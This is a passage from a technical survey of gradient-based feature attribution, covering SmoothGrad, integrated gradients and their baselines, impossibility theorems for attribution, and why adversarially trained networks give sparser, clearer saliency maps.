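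The choice of formula mattered as much as the choice of model. Averaging the numbers in each word's gradient, instead of taking the gradient's length, made positive and negative values cancel, and the share for BERT fell to between 0.34 and 0.46. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gave 0.29 to 0.59 for BERT but found the single planted word every time for the LSTM. These figures come from one training run per model. Invented words that appear nowhere else are also presumably easier to find than a shortcut made of ordinary words.

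### Looking for a cue nobody has told you about

Bastings and colleagues knew which words to look for, but someone inspecting a real model for a spurious cue usually doesn't know what the cue is. A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added one of three cues to the training images of a single class: a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background.

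To confirm that a network relied on the cue, the researchers added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if it reassigned more than 85% of these images to the class associated with the cue. They also trained normal networks, which reassigned fewer than 10%. They then gave both kinds of network images with the cue and compared each gradient map with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A similarity of 1 is a perfect match, and unrelated images score close to 0.

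| Images | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Gradient saliency highlights the tag nearly as strongly when the network ignores it as when the network relies on it. For the dogs, the map from the network that ignored the tag matched the ideal map better than the map from the network that relied on it. The results for stripes were similar, and none of the attribution methods tested reliably revealed the blurred background.

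One likely reason for the false alarms is that a tag has sharp edges, which can show up in gradient maps even when a network has random weights. *Feature salience* (2026) argues more generally that explanations are driven by how much a structure stands out visually rather than by how informative it is for the task. It warns that tests with conspicuous planted objects, such as artificial lesions in medical images, may make attribution methods look better than they are.

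Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge networks that classify dog breeds. The participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated how likely they were to recommend each network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only some of them about the possible cues. The saliency maps came from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an image, so the study didn't test the plain gradient.

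People who saw only the predictions gave the networks that relied on a cue a median rating of 4. People who also saw saliency maps gave them a median of 3, whether or not they knew about the cues, and gave normal networks a 4. The maps may have made people a little more cautious, but didn't lead them to reject the networks that relied on a cue. The only group with a median below 3 knew about the cues and used a different tool, TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on a concept that the user specifies. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes that some explanations may help to detect unknown cues.

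Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects that a network relies on a particular cue to compute the saliency map for an image that contains the cue and for the class associated with it. But that person can also add the cue to other images and count how many of the network's labels change, as the researchers did to check their own networks. This measures the network's dependence on the cue directly, without a saliency map.

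### Where the right answers come from

Recent benchmarks specify the correct score for every feature. *XAI-Units* (2025) sets the weights of small networks by hand and derives the correct scores from them. This removes doubt about what the network computes, though a network built by hand may not resemble a trained one. The paper also defines the correct scores relative to a baseline, so they measure each feature's contribution. By that standard, the plain gradient gives the wrong scores in the earlier example of the two investments.

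*AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses trained networks instead. It generates tables of 5,000 records with 20 features and three classes, and takes the correct scores from the formula that produced the labels. In the simplest dataset, only five features affect the label, and the correct score for each is its weight times its distance from the average, as a share of the total. But a trained network may not have learned that formula. The benchmark evaluates only the records that the network classifies correctly, about 840 to 920 out of 1,000. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a network can label a record correctly while using the features differently from the formula. An attribution method that accurately reported this difference would be rated lower.

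## Do averaging, path integrals or robust training fix the problem?

SmoothGrad and integrated gradients combine gradients from many inputs instead of using the gradient at one. Adversarial training changes the network itself so that its plain gradient is easier to read. Each method fixes some of the failures described so far, but SmoothGrad's scores depend on the noise level, integrated gradients' scores depend on the baseline, and the scores after adversarial training describe a different network.

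### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input n times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy, and averages the results:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ_k ∇S(x + z_k)

Each z_k is a new draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves that, with enough copies, this average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at x is the average of S over noisy copies of x. A SmoothGrad map therefore correctly measures the sensitivity of the smoothed model rather than the original classifier.

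The function x + 0.01·sin(1000x) has an overall slope of 1, but its derivative at x = 0 is 11. Averaging the derivative over noise with σ = 0.001 only lowers the score to 7.1, while σ = 0.005 lowers it to 1.00. The noise has to be wide compared with the wiggles, and nobody knows in advance how wide a real network's wiggles are.

The proof applies only if the derivatives keep their signs during averaging. Averaging their absolute values prevents positive and negative fluctuations from cancelling, so the result isn't the gradient of the smoothed model. Someone who wants a map without signs should take absolute values after averaging.

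SmoothGrad can also detect a saturated feature if the noise is large enough to move some copies of the input out of the saturated region. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the score is the share of noisy copies that fall below 1, which is 2% for σ = 0.5 and 16% for σ = 1.

SmoothGrad doesn't help with redundant features in the malware detector f = x1(x2 + x3 − x2·x3). For an app with all three permissions, the plain gradient is (1,0,0). Independent, zero-mean noise doesn't change the average of any derivative of f, so SmoothGrad also gives (1,0,0), however much noise we add. But half the noisy copies have x3 above 1, which no app can have. If we instead draw every feature uniformly from 0.5 to 1, the scores become 0.94 for x1 and 0.19 for each of the others. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad's image maps to samples outside the valid range, and puts its share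 as high as 12.62%.

*SmoothGrad* (2017), which introduced the averaging method, also found that training a network on noisy images makes its maps sharper, and that doing both gives the most coherent maps. Unlike averaging, noisy training changes the network, so the maps may be clearer partly because the network uses different features.

### Integrating along a path

Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. It averages each feature's derivative along the line and multiplies the average by how far the feature moved:

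IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_i(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the method. The scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over a few dozen or a few hundred steps.

When S = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line between them and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The plain gradient at x = 2 is 0, so integration fixes the saturation problem here. But the score depends on the baseline. A baseline of 1 gives a score of 0, because the derivative is 0 from 1 to 2, and a baseline of −1 gives 3 × 2/3 = 2. With only one feature, the score always equals the change in output from the baseline to the input.

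The baseline can also change the ranking of features. These are the scores for the app (1,1,1):

| Baseline | Permissions in the baseline | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | none | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| (1,0,0) | address book | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0,1,1) | texts, internet | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5,0.5,0.5) | average of all eight combinations | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Every row is a correct answer to a different question. The second, for example, explains why the detector flags this app but not one that can only read the address book. The meaning of each baseline is less clear for images. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which black, white, blurred and random baselines, all reasonable, could highlight entirely different regions of the same image.

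The straight line is a choice too. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) gives the formula for any curve r from one input to another:

score of feature i = ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_i(r(t)) × r_i′(t) dt

where r_i′(t) is the speed at which feature i changes. The scores still add up to the difference in output, but the way they divide it depends on the order in which the features change, as it does when an attack recomputes the gradient.

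The 2017 paper claimed that only integrated gradients satisfies its axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point out that later work found counterexamples. They prove that, within a class of attribution methods, only integrated gradients satisfies each of four other sets of axioms. This is a good argument for using the straight-line path, but it doesn't determine which baseline to use.

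### Letting an attack choose the baseline

Adversarial gradient integration (AGI) uses an adversarial attack to find the baseline. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), AGI picks a class other than the predicted one, follows the gradient to an adversarial example of that class, and accumulates the gradients along this path. It then averages the scores over several randomly chosen classes. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) notes that AGI differs from integrated gradients only in its paths and baselines.

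*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) justifies such methods by arguing that if the baseline always changes the model's output, attribution amounts to finding the features that change the decision. A related method, AttEXplore, computes each step of the attack from several copies of the image, each with random changes to its frequency components, which range from coarse shapes to fine detail. *ABE* (2025) says that this explores a wider range of paths than AGI, which uses only targeted attacks.

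An adversarial example used as a baseline may look the same as the original image, in which case the scores explain a difference that people can't see. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* had warned against such baselines because the scores can include artefacts of how the baseline was constructed. It recommended a baseline with no signal, such as a black image.

Attack paths also share some of the plain gradient's weaknesses. If each step moves the input straight down the gradient of the predicted class's output, each feature moves in proportion to its derivative. Multiplying that movement by the derivative gives a score proportional to the derivative squared. If the path is so short that the gradient hardly changes, this score ranks the features in the same order as the plain gradient. At (1,1,1), the attack lowers only x1, while the derivatives for x2 and x3 stay at 0, so x1 gets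 all the credit, whereas integrated gradients with a baseline of (0,0,0) gave x2 and x3 0.17 each.

Using an attack removes the need to choose a baseline, but the user must then choose the attack, and its details matter as well. Yavari and colleagues modified AttEXplore so that they could disturb coarse shapes and fine detail by different amounts. They tested it on five ImageNet classifiers with the Insertion Score, which restores the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks how quickly the network's confidence returns. Their version scored higher than AttEXplore on four of the five, by up to 15.4%. But its scores differed by 19% to 36% between the best and worst balance of coarse and fine, and the best balance depended on the network. A higher Insertion Score also didn't consistently mean that the map fell on the labelled object.

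### What complete scores cannot tell you about small changes

Integrated gradients can give a feature a positive score even when raising it wouldn't raise the output, and a score of zero even when the feature matters. People often assume otherwise. Three functions show why this assumption is wrong, each with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 2.

| Function | Integrated gradients | Slope at x = 2 |
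|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 0 |
| x/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 1 | −1 |

All three functions equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness each gets a score of 1. Near the input, though, one is flat, one is rising and one is falling.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this to methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score its function would get alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

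They treat reading an explanation as a hypothesis test. Someone wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows when one feature moves by up to δ, for example whether the output rises or falls. A test is any rule, possibly with some randomness, that turns the scores into an answer. For each behaviour, they take the model on which the test is least likely to be right. Their theorem then gives

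(lowest chance of being right on a rising model) + (lowest chance of being right on a falling model) ≤ 1

Guessing by coin flip reaches 1, with a half for each, so no test based on the scores is guaranteed to do better. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours.

The proof uses the freedom that the table illustrates. Because the baseline lies outside the range being studied, we can choose any behaviour near the input and any score, then bend the function between the input and the baseline until the output at the baseline produces that score. This changes nothing near the input. Linearity extends the argument to many features because it lets us build a model that depends on only one of them. The model class must be rich enough to contain these bent functions, as ReLU networks of reasonable size are.

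The plain gradient avoids this problem because it doesn't use the baseline. In the table, it gives three different answers, each correct for a small enough change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a test based on the gradient can perfectly separate models that barely respond to tiny changes from models that respond clearly. Their result uses a single distance for a whole class of models, so it can hold only if the class excludes functions that curve arbitrarily sharply. For example, the functions 0 and 1000x² have the same derivative at x = 0, but at x = 0.1 the second equals 10.

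It is less clear how much this matters for a particular trained network. The theorem is a worst-case result, showing only that some pair of models in the class would defeat the test, and ordinary training may rarely produce such models. The theorem also concerns sensitivity, while integrated gradients measures contribution. A score of 1 in the table correctly measures how much the output has risen from the baseline.

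Bilodeau and colleagues answer part of this objection with a much simpler class of models, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. When x = 1 and the baselines meet a mild condition, the score has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of these models.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and moved single features by up to 10% of their range. They tested whether each method could predict if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether it could pick out features with an unusually large effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. This is fairly strong evidence against using complete scores to predict the effect of small changes. However, the image tests changed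 single pixels, and people normally use a saliency map to look at whole regions.

Their alternative is to change the feature and run the model. Suppose the output can never change more than L times as fast as the feature, and we want to detect an effect of at least ε somewhere within a distance δ. If we try n random values, the test never raises a false alarm, and the chance that it finds a real effect is at least

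1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 for ten features. That is feasible for testing a suspicious watermark of ten pixels, but searching all the combinations of pixels in a photograph would take far too many runs.

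### Rankings of correlated features

Another impossibility result concerns importance rankings for a whole model instead of scores for one input. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider features that are strongly correlated, and ask for a ranking with three properties:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's importance scores do.
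- It is stable if it stays the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed.
- It is complete if it ranks every pair of features. (This has nothing to do with scores adding up.)

The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that gives the first a higher score and another that gives the second a higher score. A complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other. If the ranking is also stable, it must keep the same order for both models, so it contradicts the scores of one of them.

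Suppose two columns of a table are identical and the label equals their shared value. A model that uses only the first column and a model that uses only the second are both always right, but no single ranking of the columns by how much a model relies on them describes both models.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption. Caraker and colleagues argue that the assumption holds whenever the features play symmetric roles in the data and the training method has no built-in bias toward any of them. It may fail if one feature is clearly the better predictor. In their survey of 77 public datasets, rankings were unstable in 68%, so the problem doesn't seem limited to exact copies.

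One remedy is to train many models, average their importance scores, and report a tie when two features can't be separated. If two columns are identical, and one model uses only the first while another uses only the second, the average gives each column half the importance. That describes what the training method tends to produce, but it is wrong for either model alone, so it wouldn't help someone who has to explain a decision made by one of them.

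They also wrongly describe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as proving that an attribution method cannot satisfy both completeness and linearity, since integrated gradients satisfies both.

### Why robust models have clearer gradients

The gradient maps of robust models are usually less grainy than those of standard models and follow the object more closely, and they did much better in Shah and colleagues' tests.

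*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) finds that saliency maps tend to align more closely with the image as robustness grows. The connection is exact for a linear model with score w·x, where the distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x| / ‖w‖, or the length of x times the absolute cosine of the angle between x and w. Among images of the same length, those further from the boundary therefore align more closely with the gradient. In deep networks, the connection was stronger when the network was closer to linear. A map can therefore resemble the image because the image is far from the boundary, so the resemblance doesn't show that every visible part of the image matters to the classifier.

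For a linear classifier we can also see which weights adversarial training removes. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, consider an attacker who may change every feature by up to ε. The worst change moves each feature against the sign of its weight, so the loss becomes

g(ε Σ|w_i| − y·(w·x))

where y is the correct label, 1 or −1, and g is an increasing function such as the logistic loss. Every weight now has a cost proportional to ε. Training tends to shrink the weight of any feature whose average association with the label is weaker than ε.

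We would want this for the classifier that predicts class 1 when 5a + b exceeds 6. Feature a carries no information about the label, so adversarial training pushes its weight towards zero, while b keeps its weight as long as ε is small enough. The new classifier's gradient ranks b first, as model reliance did. Chalasani and colleagues proved their result only for networks with one layer, but in experiments on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, adversarial training also gave deep networks sparser integrated gradients maps, with little loss of accuracy.

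Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend the theory to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They study a close variant of adversarial training in which the attacker may again change every feature by up to ε. As the data and the network grow and ε shrinks at a suitable rate, training selects, from the classifiers with the lowest possible loss, one that minimises

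(average over the data of Σ_i |∂S/∂x_i|) + α × (complexity of the network)

Here α depends on the strength of the penalty on large weights relative to ε. Penalties on absolute values tend to set many entries exactly to zero, which would explain the sparse maps.

Their experiments with deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fit this explanation. Even a small ε, which hardly affected accuracy, made the gradients smaller and sparser. Counting derivatives below a fixed threshold is a doubtful measure of sparsity, because dividing all the logits by ten would also raise the count. But Lunk and colleagues found the same trend with a measure that ignores scale. As the theory predicts, that measure did not rise when they instead limited the Euclidean length of the attack.

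Sparsity doesn't explain why the remaining scores fall on the object. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) assume that real images lie on a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. A gradient then has a part along this surface and a part pointing away from it. They prove that, for tiny amounts of noise, the share of the gradient pointing away from the surface equals the share of the output's response to noise that comes from noise in those directions.

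Suppose x1 and x2 are equal in every record, either both 1 or both −1, and the label is their sign. The scores 5x1 − 4x2 and 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 are identical on every real record. We can split the first gradient into two parts:

(5, −4) = (0.5, 0.5) + (4.5, −4.5)

Only the (0.5, 0.5) part of the first classifier's gradient affects its output on real records. The (4.5, −4.5) part lets an attacker flip the label by changing each feature by 0.12, whereas the second classifier withstands changes of up to 1. A penalty on large gradients can remove the (4.5, −4.5) part without any loss of accuracy, so training with the penalty removes that part first.

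On CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. As robust training got stronger, the networks first became less sensitive to changes away from the surface. With still stronger training, they also became less sensitive to changes along it, and accuracy fell steeply. The gradients looked most natural at an intermediate strength, so more robustness doesn't always produce a better saliency map.

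They judged how natural a gradient looked by comparing it with the direction in which an image-generating model would make the picture more typical of its class. That direction can include details that are typical of the class but don't distinguish it from others. They acknowledge that this direction only approximates the gradient of an ideal classifier, and that they have no rigorous proof that robust training must have this effect.

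### The robust model is a different model

The two classifiers with x1 = x2 also show why an explanation of a robust model doesn't explain the standard model it replaces. They agree on every real record, but scrambling x1 makes the standard classifier, 5x1 − 4x2, wrong half the time, while scrambling x2 never makes it wrong. The robust classifier treats both features alike, so its gradient would suggest that the standard classifier uses x2 as much as x1, but the standard classifier gives x2 a weight with the wrong sign.

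The same is true of 5a + b. After adversarial training the weight of a is near zero, but the original classifier is still vulnerable to an attacker who changes a. Someone who audits a standard model by training a robust copy and reading the copy's clearer saliency map could miss the weakness they should be looking for.

If the robust model is the one in use, explaining it is reasonable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarially trained networks typically did better than standard ones on a version of the pixel-removal test ROAD, but their maps could be less stable relative to changes in the output. This may be partly because a robust network's output changes less, and dividing the change in the map by a smaller number gives a larger ratio. Robust training also somewhat reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

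The benefit may not carry over to other kinds of data either. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that outside images, the features a robust model uses don't necessarily match patterns people recognise, and adversarial training can make explanations less faithful there.

### Smoother maps or smoother networks

Many explanation methods smooth a map by, in effect, replacing the network with a smoother surrogate and explaining that instead. To measure how much this changes the explanation, Mehrpanah and colleagues define the "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the gradients of the original network and the surrogate, summed over the data. The surrogate is usually unavailable, so in practice they measure how much the method changes the graininess of the map.

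They compared methods on two networks of the same design, one with ReLUs and one with a smooth curve in place of each ReLU. Both networks classified images from Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Lower values mean smoother maps and smaller gaps.

| Method | Graininess, ReLU network | Gap | Graininess, smooth network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
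| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

On the ReLU network, SmoothGrad made the map about a quarter less grainy, with the largest gap of the four. Integrated gradients left the graininess almost unchanged, so it didn't make this network's map easier to read, even if it helps with saturated features. Smoothing the network roughly halved the graininess of the plain gradient, with no gap. On a pretrained vision transformer, SmoothGrad made hardly any difference (0.222 against 0.221).

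The trade-off is real, but "faithful" has a narrow meaning here. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, even at (1,1,1), where it misses x2 and x3. The practical measure also doesn't depend on where the scores fall, so a map that highlighted the wrong object with the right amount of grain would have no gap. The smooth network is a new network, trained separately. Its simple map is accurate, which helps anyone who can still choose which network to use, but it doesn't explain a ReLU network that is already making decisions.
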